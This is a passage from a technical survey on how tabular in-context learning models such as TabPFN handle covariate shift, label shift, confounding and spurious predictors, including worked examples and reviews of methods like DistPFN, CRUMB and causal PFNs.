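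Current tabular models still use more elaborate forms of varied pretraining. *TAFFY* builds half of its synthetic tasks from several related environments, up to four per task. Some environments reweight the rows by their features or labels, and others alter part of the causal model that generates the data. Because each environment supplies both context rows and queries, the network trains on mixed contexts but gets little training on queries from a population that its context lacks. TAFFY had the lowest average rank on all eleven benchmark suites in its evaluation, but these were general benchmarks, so the result is not evidence of how it performs on shifted queries.

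### Adjusting the attention temperature

A cheaper remedy changes one number in a trained network. Attention divides its match scores by a temperature τ before it turns them into weights, and a higher τ spreads the weight over more examples. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* derives the best τ for linear regression, using one layer with an approximation of standard attention. Suppose the inputs have a times their pretraining variance. For n examples with d features, noise variance σ² and coefficient variance b, the best temperature is approximately

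τ = a + (σ²/b + a·d) / n

With a long context, the second term vanishes and τ = a. The one-feature network's prediction was S/Λ times too large, where Λ is the pretraining variance, so dividing by a = S/Λ corrects it. A short context needs a stronger correction. For example, if the variance has doubled and there are 100 examples with 50 features and little noise, the formula gives τ = 3. In simulations where the input covariance changed, the adjustment brought the error back to about that of ideal Bayesian regression.

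The derivation assumes that the context and query share the same shifted distribution, so the temperature corrects a mismatch with pretraining but not one between context and query. In the orthogonal example above, the prediction is zero, and dividing it by any temperature still gives zero. A single temperature also can't correct features that change differently. If one feature's variance doubles and another's halves, the first needs τ = 2 and the second τ = 0.5.

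The paper also tested a language model, Llama2-7B, on science questions. Adjusting the temperature improved its answers, and a rule of thumb based on the variance and mean of the match scores gave a useful setting. But the shift in that experiment came from wrong answers in the prompt's examples, and the questions did not change. Softer attention also failed in the 12-layer networks of Naim and colleagues, so there is little evidence that temperature can fix covariate shift in a deep model.

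### Shifted queries in microbiome data

*Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) studied a real gap between context and queries, using data on gut bacteria. Each row is a sample from one person, each column is the share of one species in it, and the label is a diagnosis such as liver cirrhosis or type 2 diabetes. Most entries are zero, either because the species is absent or because the sequencing missed it. A laboratory with more sensitive equipment would record fewer zeros for the same patients.

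The six datasets were small, with 54 to 344 people and several hundred species each. Perciballi and colleagues altered only the queries, not the context rows. They kept the species that best predicted the diagnosis unchanged and altered the others in one of three ways: they removed the most abundant species, turned small values into zeros, or replaced zeros with values that the same species had in other samples. They tested four foundation models (TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT and ContextTab) and two conventional tree-based methods (random forest and XGBoost).

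The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random person without it. Random guessing gives 50%. Filling in zeros hurt performance most, and it improved no model on any dataset. TabDPT lost up to 32 percentage points. TabICL and ContextTab also had many significant losses, while TabPFN and the two tree methods had fewer.

Adding zeros, by contrast, improved TabDPT by up to 20 points, while TabICL lost up to 11 points and ContextTab up to 12. Removing abundant species mostly had mild effects, though it improved the tree methods by up to about 11 points on one diabetes dataset. The average also does not show how much individual predictions changed. On the inflammatory bowel disease dataset, the strongest removal changed about 55% of the predicted diagnoses, though each test fold has only about five patients of the rarer class.

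Perciballi and colleagues suggest that TabDPT works by matching a query to similar context rows, and that a query with few zeros no longer resembles any of them. This would explain why the model performs worse when zeros disappear and better when they are added, but they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

The experiment also introduces concept shift, because the same recorded value can mean something different after the change. The shares in a row must sum to one, so Perciballi and colleagues rescaled the whole row after each change, including the protected species. If the filled-in values double a row's total, a protected species drops from 10% to 5% although nothing about the patient has changed. The harshest setting also filled almost every zero, leaving 1%, which is probably far more than new equipment would fill. But all the models received the same altered queries, and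 the tree methods lost less, so the extra losses of TabDPT, TabICL and ContextTab probably reflect how those models use the context.

### Matching the context to the queries

If some labelled rows resemble the new queries, a user can build the context from those rows. *CRUMB* sorts the queries into clusters, 20 by default, and selects for each cluster a small set of labelled rows that resembles the cluster as a whole. It then runs the PFN once per cluster, with the selected rows as context.

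The selection aims for a low maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of points. With κ as a measure of similarity between two points, it is

MMD² = average κ(row, row′) − 2 · average κ(row, query) + average κ(query, query′)

The first term penalises selected rows that are close to one another, because rows bunched around the centre of a cluster would leave its edges uncovered. The second rewards rows close to the queries, and the third does not depend on which rows the method selects. The method builds the set greedily, adding the rows that improve the score most at each step.

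Clustering the queries is essential. On ordinary benchmarks, matching one context to all the queries at once was only marginally better than choosing rows at random, because the queries as a whole already resembled the labelled data. Matching helps more within a single cluster, whose queries usually differ from the labelled data as a whole.

To simulate covariate shift, *CRUMB* ranks the rows of a dataset along the direction in which they vary most and takes labelled data only from the lower half. The queries come from a window of the same width, which slides from the lower half to the upper half. A row's position depends only on its features, so P(Y | X) stays the same, as the strict definition of covariate shift requires.

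The table compares this method's accuracy with that of Mixture of In-Context Prompters (MICP), averaged over three datasets and three PFNs. MICP clusters the labelled data instead, prepares one context for each cluster and sends each query to the nearest one.

| Overlap between queries and labelled rows | CRUMB | MICP |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Half | 78.8% | 66.3% |
| None | 69.9% | 52.8% |

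MICP designs its contexts around the old population, so they suit the queries less and less as the window moves. CRUMB loses almost no accuracy until half the overlap is gone. In the last row, the queries and the labelled data are separate only along the direction used for ranking, and may still be similar in other respects. This probably helps explain why CRUMB's accuracy is still 70%.

MICP is the only competitor in this test, so the test can't show whether choosing rows is better than using all of them. In the main benchmark, which had no simulated shift, the full context came first with an average rank of 2.2. CRUMB, which could use only a tenth of the rows, averaged 3.0. This is expected because under pure covariate shift every labelled row is still correct, and an ideal learner gains nothing by discarding some. Selection helps when a table is too large to process whole, or when irrelevant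 rows make the network's predictions worse.

The classical alternative is to keep all the rows and weight each one by Q(x) / P(x), its frequency among the queries divided by its frequency in the context. PFNs generally have no input for such weights, but a user can get a similar effect by resampling rows in proportion to them. Weighting reduces the effective sample size to about (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w. Suppose patients over 80 make up 100 of the 1,000 context records but half of the queries. Their records get a weight of 5 and the others 0.56, so the effective sample size is about 360.

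Both methods fail if the labelled data contain no rows like the queries. P(x) is then zero, so the weight is undefined, and there are no similar rows to select. Detectors for shifted inputs can at least flag such queries.

Matching also uses only the recorded features. A row can resemble the query in every column and still have an outdated label, or come from a patient who differs in something nobody recorded. *CRUMB* needs all the queries in advance, and its distances may work poorly on tables with many columns or mixed data types.

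Selecting rows by their features does not change P(Y | X), but selecting them by their labels does. For example, a bank that discards most of its repaid loans to balance the two classes in its context creates a label shift.

### Correcting for label shift

When a disease becomes more common but looks the same in the people who have it, Bayes' rule shows how the prediction should change:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

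Let P stand for the context's population and Q for the queries'. Since P(x | y) is the same in both, the correct probability for a query is

Q(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · Q(y) / P(y)

The prior-ratio correction multiplies the model's probability for each class by that class's frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose 10% of the context rows are positive and the model gives a query a 0.3 chance of being positive. If half the queries are positive, the correction gives

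positive: 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5

negative: 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.39

and 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.39) = 0.79. The query's features were strong evidence from the start, being 3.9 times as likely in a positive case as in a negative one. The low share of positives in the context had kept the prediction down.

With two classes, the correction keeps the queries in the same order and changes only the cut-off. In the example, the cut-off for predicting a positive drops from 0.5 to 0.1 on the model's original probability. AUROC depends only on the order, so the damage from label shift will not show up in a study that reports only AUROC.

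The formula requires that the model's probabilities were right for the context's population and that P(X | Y) has stayed the same. One shift in TAFFY's pretraining breaks the second condition by changing the features within each class while keeping the class frequencies fixed. The prior ratio is then 1 for every class, so the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The user also needs Q(Y), the class frequencies among the queries, whose labels are unknown. Sometimes a recent count is available. Otherwise, a standard method starts with a guess, uses it to correct all the predictions, averages the corrected probabilities over the queries to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. The estimate is noisy, so the method can introduce a correction where none is needed.

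### DistPFN

*Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces DistPFN, a correction that avoids estimating Q(Y). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in it that TabPFN often overfits to the majority class of its context. In one example from the study, reported by Papernotes (2026), a site that summarises research papers, TabPFN-v2 assigned 98.3% of the test cases to the majority class. That isn't necessarily a mistake. If 10% of cases are positive, a query's features have to be more than nine times as likely in a positive case as in a negative one before "positive" becomes the better guess, and in many tables few queries reach that level.

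The new prediction squares the model's probability for each class, divides it by the class's frequency in the context, and rescales:

new p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)² / P(y)

Compared with the exact correction, the model's own prediction for the query has taken the place of Q(y). Writing the two-class case in odds shows the effect. Let π be the odds of a positive in the context, and L the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as likely the query's features are in a positive case as in a negative one. Then the three predictions are

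original odds: L · π

exact correction: L · (odds of a positive among the queries)

DistPFN: L² · π

So DistPFN keeps the context's class frequencies and counts the evidence from the features twice. In the earlier example, it raises 0.3 to 0.62. The exact probability is 0.79 if half the queries are positive, 0.30 if the share is still 10%, and 0.04 if it has fallen to 1%. DistPFN returns 0.62 in all three cases because its formula does not depend on the query population.

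Despite this, it did well in a test on 253 datasets. According to Papernotes, Lee and colleagues resampled the contexts to favour, to varying degrees, classes that are rare among the queries. The correction raised TabPFN-v2's average accuracy over the shifted versions from 77.5% to 78.9%, and at the strongest shift from 72.7% to 76.9%. A variant called DistPFN-T, which adjusts the strength of the correction according to how far the prediction departs from the context's class frequencies, averaged 79.2%. A version that used the queries' true class frequencies reached 79.6%, so a better estimate of those frequencies could add little.

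Without a shift, accuracy was 81.8% with or without DistPFN. The iterative method described above lost 1.7 points here, which is the main practical argument for DistPFN. The unchanged accuracy is a little surprising. With 10% positives in the context, DistPFN predicts a positive whenever the original probability exceeds 0.25. If the original probabilities were right and nothing had shifted, every query between 0.25 and 0.5 would get the less likely class. Either few queries fell in that band or TabPFN's probabilities for the rare classes were too low. Accuracy can also stay the same while the adjusted outputs stop working as probabilities, since a correct 0.3 would become 0.62.

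The direction of the shift also matters. The resampled contexts overstate classes that are rare among the queries, and giving the features extra weight helps to counter this. If the context's majority class becomes even more common among the queries, the exact correction moves borderline predictions towards it. DistPFN can move them away from it, as in the example where positives fall to 1%. A user who knows the new class frequencies even roughly is therefore better off using the exact correction.

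Papernotes also reports that DistPFN-T raised accuracy on two datasets with natural shifts, from 58.9% to 60.0% for diabetes and from 79.5% to 79.9% for income. Natural shifts often change more than the class frequencies, and reweighting the classes cannot correct for those other changes.

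## Confounding

A hidden cause of both a feature and the label does no harm as long as it affects the context and the queries in the same way. In the hospital example, the ward column even helped, because it reflected how ill the patients were, which nobody had recorded.

Predictions based on the feature become unreliable when its link to the hidden cause changes, as at a hospital that puts patients in whichever bed is free. They also become unreliable when someone acts on the feature, because moving a patient from ward B to ward A does not make the patient less ill.

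### Prediction and intervention

Suppose a hospital's nurses phone some patients after discharge, mostly the severe cases. The records show who got a call but not who was severely ill.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Receive a call | 90% | 10% |
| Readmitted with a call | 70% | 10% |
| Readmitted without a call | 80% | 20% |

A call lowers every patient's risk of readmission by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 70% for severe cases and from 20% to 10% for the rest. But nine in ten of the patients who get a call are severe cases, so their readmission rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%. Only one in ten of the other patients are severe cases, so their rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the calls look harmful in the records.

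Let X = 1 stand for a call and Y = 1 for readmission. P(Y | X = x) describes the patients who happen to have X = x, which gives the 64% and 26%. P(Y | do(X = x)) describes what would happen if someone set X to x for everybody. Severity then no longer affects who gets a call, so the mix of patients is that of the whole hospital:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

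Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they suit different decisions. Planning next month's beds requires 64% and 26%, while deciding whether to phone more patients requires 40% and 50%. Someone who used the first pair for the second decision might cancel a useful programme. Ordinary PFN pretraining rewards a model for predicting 64% and 26%.

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, give a formula for the discrepancy when the hidden cause U adds to the outcome and does not alter the treatment's effect:

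observed difference = true effect + γ · (mean of U with treatment − mean of U without)

Here γ is the effect of U on the outcome. Severity adds 0.6 to the risk of readmission, and the share of severe cases is 0.9 among patients who got a call and 0.1 among those who didn't, so the bias is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48. Adding the true effect of −0.10 gives the observed difference of 0.38. More records would make the estimate of 0.38 more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

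Acting on a feature also creates a context–query shift. If the hospital starts phoning everyone, the readmission rate after a call drops from 64% to 40%, but it is still 64% in the old records.

*When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines confounding shift more narrowly, as a change in P(Y | Z), where Z is the confounder. With two classes and a yes-or-no confounder, it measures the shift by the change in the ratio P(Y=1 | Z=1) / P(Y=1 | Z=0). This measure misses some harmful changes. For example, when a hospital stops sending severe cases to ward B, severe patients are as likely to return as before, so the ratio stays the same even though the ward column has become useless. The paper's experiments tune a prompt by gradient descent, so they do not test learning from labelled examples in the prompt.

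### How a measurement artefact gains weight

The most detailed analysis of confounding in in-context learners is *Entangled by Design* (2026), by Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues. Their running example is a hospital whose measurements contain both a patient's true health, C, and an artefact of the local equipment, S. A hidden factor U, such as demographics, influences both the artefact and the outcome Y. With one column for each signal, the model is

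S = β_S · U + noise + μ

Y = β_C · C + β_Y · U + noise

X = (C, α · S)

The offset μ differs between sites, and α sets the scale of the artefact's column. Within a site, C and S each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. S has no effect on Y, but U influences both, so their covariance is ρ_S = β_S · β_Y. The covariance of C with Y is ρ_C = β_C.

The in-context learner in the proof is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights. Since C and S are uncorrelated, the weight on each column depends only on that column's own variance and covariance with the label:

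w_C = ρ_C / (1 + λ)

w_S = α · ρ_S / (α² + λ)

To measure the model's reliance on the artefact, Vlontzos and colleagues replace a query's S with a value from another site and record how far the prediction moves. They do the same with C and divide the first average movement by the second. They call the result the Causal Sensitivity Ratio (CSR):

CSR = E|w_S · α · ΔS| / E|w_C · ΔC| = α² / (α² + λ) · ρ_S / ρ_C · (1 + λ) · κ

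Here κ is the average size of a swap in S divided by the average size of a swap in C. It is above 1 because the sites' different offsets make the swaps in S larger. With offsets 1.5 standard deviations apart, κ is 1.516.

When α = 1, ρ_S = 0.7 and ρ_C = 0.3, the artefact is the stronger signal. The terms in λ cancel, and the formula gives 0.7 / 0.3 × 1.516 = 3.54, compared with 3.56 in the experiment. Swapping the artefact moved the predictions about three and a half times as much as swapping the patient's health. This is partly because the artefact swaps were larger, since the weights differ by a factor of only 2.3.

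The formula is much less accurate when α is not 1. The table compares its values with the measured ratios for the same ρ_S and ρ_C and a penalty of 0.001.

| α | Formula | Ridge regression, measured | TabPFN, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.22 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 2.15 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 5.78 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 6.51 | 8.55 |

Vlontzos and colleagues treat the rise with α as support for the theory, but the formula increases by only about 10% over this range, while the measured ratio for ridge regression increased more than sixfold. A separate robustness test in the paper gives 4.87 for the setting that otherwise gives 3.56. The dependence on ρ_S / ρ_C has better support. Across 16 combinations of ρ_S and ρ_C at α = 1, ρ_S / ρ_C correlated with the measured ratio at 0.997 for ridge regression and 0.979 for TabPFN.

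### Why regularisation and more context do not help

A stronger penalty shrinks both w_S and w_C but never brings w_S to zero. At α = 1, raising λ from near zero to 1 halves both weights, from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.35 and 0.15, so their ratio is unchanged. In the experiment, the CSR stayed between 3.56 and 3.65 as λ rose from 0.0001 to 2.

More context makes the estimated covariances more accurate, but the covariance between S and Y is real, so its estimate converges to 0.7 rather than zero. The ratio for ridge regression rose from 2.00 with 16 rows to 3.48 with 512 when the artefact was the stronger signal, and fell from 1.09 to 0.79 when health was stronger. TabPFN followed the same pattern, so a longer context increased its reliance on whichever signal was stronger.

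The proof depends on ridge regression giving each column one weight for all rows. A nonlinear model could in principle avoid the problem, for instance by detecting that the rows form one cluster per site and measuring each value of S relative to its own cluster. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and report no sign of it in TabPFN. This approach would not work with a context from a single site, which has no such clusters. A PFN's prediction also depends on its pretraining prior, which the proof does not account for. TabPFN had a higher ratio than ridge regression in only 15 of 64 settings, mostly those with a strong artefact.

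### What changes at the test sites

Vlontzos and colleagues motivate their work with a new hospital where the correlation between artefact and outcome breaks down, but their stated data-generating process does not include such a change. Each test site draws a new offset μ, but β_S and β_Y stay the same, so S is as informative about U as before once the offset is removed.

A short derivation shows why this matters. Suppose a ridge model with α = 1 and a negligible penalty has learned the weight ρ_S at the first site. At the new site, the offset differs by δ and the covariance between S and Y is ρ′. Compared with ignoring S, using it changes the mean squared error by

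ρ_S² · (1 + δ²) − 2 · ρ_S · ρ′

| New site, with ρ_S = 0.7 | Change in squared error from using S |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | −0.49 |
| Offset moves by 1.5, link intact | +0.61 |
| Link disappears, offset unchanged | +0.49 |
| Link reverses, offset unchanged | +1.47 |

If only the offset changes, S does harm when the offset moves by more than one standard deviation. Centring S, by subtracting each site's average from its rows, restores the full benefit of −0.49 and needs no labels from the new site. Centring does not help if the link itself disappears or reverses.

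The experiments therefore show that in-context learners give weight to a confounded feature, but not how much damage this does when the confounding changes. The experiments measure only the damage from a change in calibration, similar to the change at the hospital described earlier, which began to count the day of admission as an extra night.

### Changing the context to weaken the artefact

Vlontzos and colleagues test two remedies that don't change the model's weights. Environment-stratified sampling draws the same number of context rows from each site. S-swap keeps each row and adds a copy with the same label and C but an S taken from another site, so the artefact no longer predicts the label in the copies.

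Both remedies reduced the CSR. The table shows the results at α = 1, ρ_S = 0.7 and ρ_C = 0.3, with the root mean squared error at the test sites.

| Context | Ridge CSR | Ridge error | TabPFN CSR | TabPFN error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.560 | 5.146 | 5.777 | 3.486 |
| Environment-stratified | 1.272 | 3.449 | 2.170 | 3.176 |
| S-swap | 0.926 | 3.387 | 0.067 | 3.539 |

The ridge formula suggests why mixing sites works. The sites' offsets change S but not Y, so they add to the variance of S without adding to its covariance with Y. The offsets in the experiment have a variance of 2.25, so with many sites the weight on S would fall from 0.7 to 0.7 / 3.25 = 0.22, and the CSR from 3.54 to 1.09. The experiment had three training sites and reached a CSR of 1.27.

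Vlontzos and colleagues describe the standard context inconsistently, in one place as rows from a single site and in another as a random pool from all sites. A random pool would already be nearly balanced, so the large improvement from stratifying suggests that the standard rows came from one site.

S-swap almost eliminated TabPFN's reliance on the artefact. Swapping S in a query changed the model's predictions by an average of 1.891 before S-swap and 0.053 after. The response to C rose from 0.144 to 1.347, so the model still responded to its inputs. However, its error at the test sites rose slightly, from 3.486 to 3.539. One likely reason is that S still carried information about U at those sites, which S-swap discarded. Environment-stratified sampling gave TabPFN a lower error than S-swap in all five settings tested.

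A low CSR is therefore not evidence of accurate predictions, and predictions can become more accurate as CSR rises. When Vlontzos and colleagues gave ridge regression extra copies of the context rows that contained only the health signal, its error fell from 5.146 to 3.796 while its CSR rose to 3.998.

S-swap also requires the user to know which columns hold the artefact. To test it without that knowledge, Vlontzos and colleagues used 16,382 human pancreas cells measured with five sequencing technologies. They compressed the gene data into components and treated five of these components as artefacts because they varied more between technologies than between cell types. The label was insulin gene activity plus half the value of the strongest artefact component.

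S-swap cut the CSR from 3.416 to 0.379 but raised the error on the held-out technologies from 1.74 to 9.12. Stratified sampling lowered the error to 1.64 and left the CSR almost unchanged. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute S-swap's large error to swapped rows that resemble no real technology. Another possible explanation is that the swap taught the model to ignore a valid feature. They had added the component directly to the label, so it was a cause of the label and presumably still predicted it in the held-out cells.

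### PFNs trained on interventions

To find out whether the phone calls work, the hospital manager needs an estimate of P(Y | do(X)), which removing a feature's influence does not provide. A group of models called causal PFNs learn to produce this estimate in context.

In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) changed what the network predicts in pretraining. The data-generating program draws a structural causal model and generates observational rows from it as the context. It then cuts every arrow into the treatment variable, sets the treatment to 0 or 1, and computes the resulting outcomes. The network receives the observational rows, a query's pre-treatment features and the chosen treatment, and has to predict the new outcome, so context and query come from different distributions by design.

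Robertson and colleagues proved that this training brings the network's output as close as possible, on average over the prior, to the true distribution of outcomes under the intervention. They point out that this doesn't guarantee that the network can estimate every causal effect. When the data are compatible with several effects, it can at best spread its probability over them.

The phone calls are such a case. Half the patients get a call, so the records contain four groups:

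- called and readmitted: 32%
- called and not readmitted: 18%
- not called and readmitted: 13%
- not called and not readmitted: 37%

Nobody knows what would have happened to each patient with the other treatment. Jung and colleagues give the standard worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about those missing outcomes. Under these bounds, the effect of a call on the risk of readmission lies between −(0.18 + 0.13) = −0.31 and 0.32 + 0.37 = 0.69. With a yes-or-no outcome, this interval is always 1 wide, however many records there are. It contains both the true effect of −0.10 and the misleading 0.38.

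Even with no hidden variables, the direction of cause and effect can be uncertain. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) generated data in which a treatment T influences an outcome Y through Y = 0.25 · T + noise. A model in which Y causes T fits equally well with this type of noise. Setting T to 2 raises the average of Y by 0.5 if T is the cause, but has no effect on Y if Y is the cause. Without further information, a causal PFN returned an equal mixture of the two answers. When given the correct direction, it returned only the correct answer.

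The prior has to supply whatever the records don't determine. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main models differ in this respect.

| Model | What its pretraining assumes |
|---|---|
| Do-PFN | A broad range of causal models, including ones where the data cannot determine the effect |
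| CausalPFN | Treatment depends only on recorded features |
| CausalFM | A separate model for each setting, such as recorded confounders, a recorded intermediate step that carries the whole effect, or an instrument |
| Reuter and colleagues' model | No hidden variables, and the user can supply known causes and non-causes |

An instrument is something that changes the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way, such as a lottery for phone calls.

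A wrong assumption leads to a wrong answer even with unlimited data. Given the phone records without severity, an ideal model that assumes no hidden confounder would estimate that calls raise the risk by 38 points, and would become more certain with every new record. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls such errors prior-induced confounding bias.

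A randomised trial shows how outcomes are distributed with and without treatment, but never both outcomes for the same patient, so it can't determine how much the treatment effect varies between patients. If each outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the individual effects is 2 − 2ρ, which is 2 if the outcomes are uncorrelated and 0.2 if ρ is 0.9. Danisman and colleagues train causal PFNs on both outcomes of each simulated patient, which improved estimates in most of their tests. The correlation that such a model applies to real patients still depends on the simulated patients it was trained on.

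### How well causal PFNs perform

On simulated data, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than TabPFN across six kinds of causal graph, with 100 datasets for each. It also beat a control model that Robertson and colleagues trained on the same prior to predict observational outcomes, so the advantage came from training on interventions rather than from a better choice of synthetic data. With an unobserved confounder, Do-PFN's prediction intervals were wide and contained the true outcomes about as often as they should.

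These tests favour Do-PFN because their datasets came from the same kind of simulator as its pretraining data. The study also used two real datasets with widely accepted causal graphs, but their reference answers came from models that Robertson and colleagues fitted to those graphs, not from experiments.

In a more demanding comparison, Jung and colleagues generated 40 causal worlds and showed each one to the models several times. The patients, treatments and outcomes stayed the same, but one extra column changed each time. It could be the confounder itself, an intermediate step between treatment and outcome, or an instrument, and any of these was enough to determine the effect. They also tested TabPFN-3.5 inside conventional statistical procedures, where TabPFN only makes predictions and a formula chosen by the researchers combines them into an effect estimate. The table gives the mean squared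 error of the estimated effects.

| Extra column | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM | TabPFN-3.5 with a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.208 | 0.360 | 0.233 | 0.143 |
| Intermediate step | 0.485 | 0.368 | 0.551 | 0.154 |
| Instrument | 0.518 | 0.371 | 0.258 | 0.336 |

An ordinary predictor with the right formula beat the causal PFNs in two of the three cases. It also had the lowest error when the extra columns were two noisy measurements of the confounder. But with an instrument, the formula divides the change in the outcome by the change in the treatment, so the estimate can become extremely large when the instrument barely affects the treatment. In the hardest test of this kind, TabPFN-3.5 had an average squared error above 19 million, compared with about 0.25 for CausalFM.

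Jung and colleagues then reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome. This leaves the treatment effect unchanged, so the estimates should not have moved, but CausalPFN's moved considerably. They also doubled the true effect, which should have doubled the estimates, but Do-PFN's estimates followed this change poorly. When they hid the confounder and gave the models nothing in its place, errors rose sharply for CausalPFN and for TabPFN-3.5 with a formula. Errors rose less for Do-PFN and CausalFM, though those two had been less accurate to begin with.

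Real trials offer a test with a known answer, because a treatment cannot affect something measured before it began. Using data from an Illinois experiment on unemployment benefits, Jung and colleagues had models estimate the effect of a bonus offer on earlier earnings. The true effect is zero, but Do-PFN's estimate of the average effect was typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations, and CausalFM's by about 0.02. The experiment was randomised, so confounding did not cause these errors.

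The introduction *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes causal foundation models as competitive with traditional estimators on causal benchmarks, while *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) points to evidence of weaker results on real medical data that differ substantially from the pretraining prior. Both can be true, because a benchmark usually guarantees that the recorded features include every confounder.

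Users can improve a model's effect estimates by telling it what they know about the causal relations in the data. On a semi-synthetic benchmark about infant health, Reuter and colleagues told their model that the recorded features were not consequences of the treatment and included every confounder. The relative error of the average effect fell from 0.67 to 0.49. Performance dropped quickly when they supplied wrong causal directions, but marking a relation as unknown did much less harm. In the phone example, however, the missing knowledge concerns a hidden variable, which their model cannot represent.

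A user also needs to know when the data cannot determine the causal effect. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticizes existing causal PFNs for returning a single number with no warning of this kind. That is too harsh on Do-PFN, which returns a full distribution. But a wide distribution can mean either that there are too few rows or that no number of rows would be enough. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, address the second possibility with a model for discrete variables. It outputs a distribution that covers the range of effects compatible with the data and the assumptions.

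### When observational rows override experimental ones

Experimental records are the usual way to settle questions that observational data leave open, so a user might add a few to the context and expect the model to rely on them. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) found that a small language model often did not rely on such records.

Xun trained transformers with about 26 million parameters from scratch on text records from simulated worlds, using one model for each type of context. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. Each model had to predict Y after interventions that set X to each of five values. An answer counted as correct if the predictions rose with X, reversed if they fell, and flat if they hardly changed.

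| Records in the context | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are about what random variation in the records would produce. With mixed records, the model got the direction wrong in 19 worlds even though its context contained direct evidence of the right answer.

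Further tests on the mixed-context model suggest that it could use the interventional records but that the observational ones interfered. Doubling the number of interventional records did not help. Removing the observational records, with no retraining, gave the correct direction in 7 of 9 worlds. In another test, Xun kept four interventional records and varied the number of observational ones. Of 37 worlds, the model was correct in 31 with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. Replacing the observational values with zeros restored much of the performance, so the records' contents mattered, not just the space they took up.

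This behaviour plausibly comes from the training data. Only a small share of the variable pairs in a training world were confounded, so the observed correlation usually had the same sign as the causal effect. Following the correlation therefore worked well on average, but the test included only cases where the signs did not match.

The 41 correct answers also need caution, because the effect of X on Y was positive in every test world and a model that always answered "positive" would have scored 50. Xun checked for this bias on CLadder, a set of textbook causal problems that includes negative effects. Where the true effect was negative, the models trained with interventional records predicted a positive one about 96% of the time. Xun then retrained with effects of both signs. On new worlds from the same simulator, the interventional-only model recovered about 74% of the true slope on average,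 so it had learned to use the evidence, while the mixed-context model recovered none. The bias towards positive answers remained on CLadder.

A larger model did not remove the interference. With 930 million parameters, the mixed-context model reversed the direction in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer, compared with 3 of 50 for the interventional-only model. Both larger models also gave many more flat answers, and the interventional-only one was correct in just 14 worlds. These are small models by current standards, and Xun did not test a causal PFN or a commercial language model. A user with both kinds of record can run the model with and without the observational rows and check whether the predicted direction changes.

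## Spurious predictors

A column may predict the label in the context and then fail on the queries because of a hidden common cause, how a hospital selects its records, when staff fill in the column, how people react to being scored by a model, or chance. In each case, the labelled rows contain a real association, but they may not show whether it will last.

### Selection, leakage, gaming and coincidence

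Suppose half of all patients are readmitted within a month, wherever they live. The hospital's database includes everyone who was readmitted, plus anyone else who came to a follow-up clinic. All the nearby patients come to the clinic, but only 20% of the distant ones do. The database therefore includes all of every 100 nearby patients, 50 of whom were readmitted. Out of every 100 distant patients, it includes the 50 who were readmitted and 10 of the other 50. Distant patients have a readmission rate of 50 / 60 = 83% in the database, compared with 50% for nearby patients, so distance is a spurious predictor created entirely by selection.

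Leakage means that a column contains information from after the moment of prediction. For example, a table used to predict readmission might count each patient's hospital visits this year. If staff export the table in December, the count for earlier patients includes any readmission, so it predicts the label very well. A patient who leaves hospital today has not been readmitted yet, so the model will tend to rate new patients as low risk.

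People can also change a feature because a model uses it. Lv and colleagues describe how someone with features x responds to a scoring rule f:

b(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − λ · c(x, x′)

Here c is the cost of changing x to x′, and λ scales that cost. Suppose the score rises by w for each unit of a feature, and the cost is half the square of the change. The best response is then to raise the feature by w / λ, so people exaggerate most on the features with the most weight. If everyone shifted by the same amount, subtracting w / λ would recover the original values, but in practice some people can alter their figures more easily than others.

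Chance matches between features and labels matter most in short prompts. In a prompt with 8 examples, four from each class, an irrelevant yes-or-no feature set by a fair coin flip for each example matches all 8 labels with probability 1/2⁸ = 1/256. With 200 such features, all independent, the expected number of perfect matches is 200/256 = 0.78, and the chance of at least one is 54%. Including features that exactly reverse the labels doubles the expected number to 1.56. With 16 examples, that number drops to 0.006.

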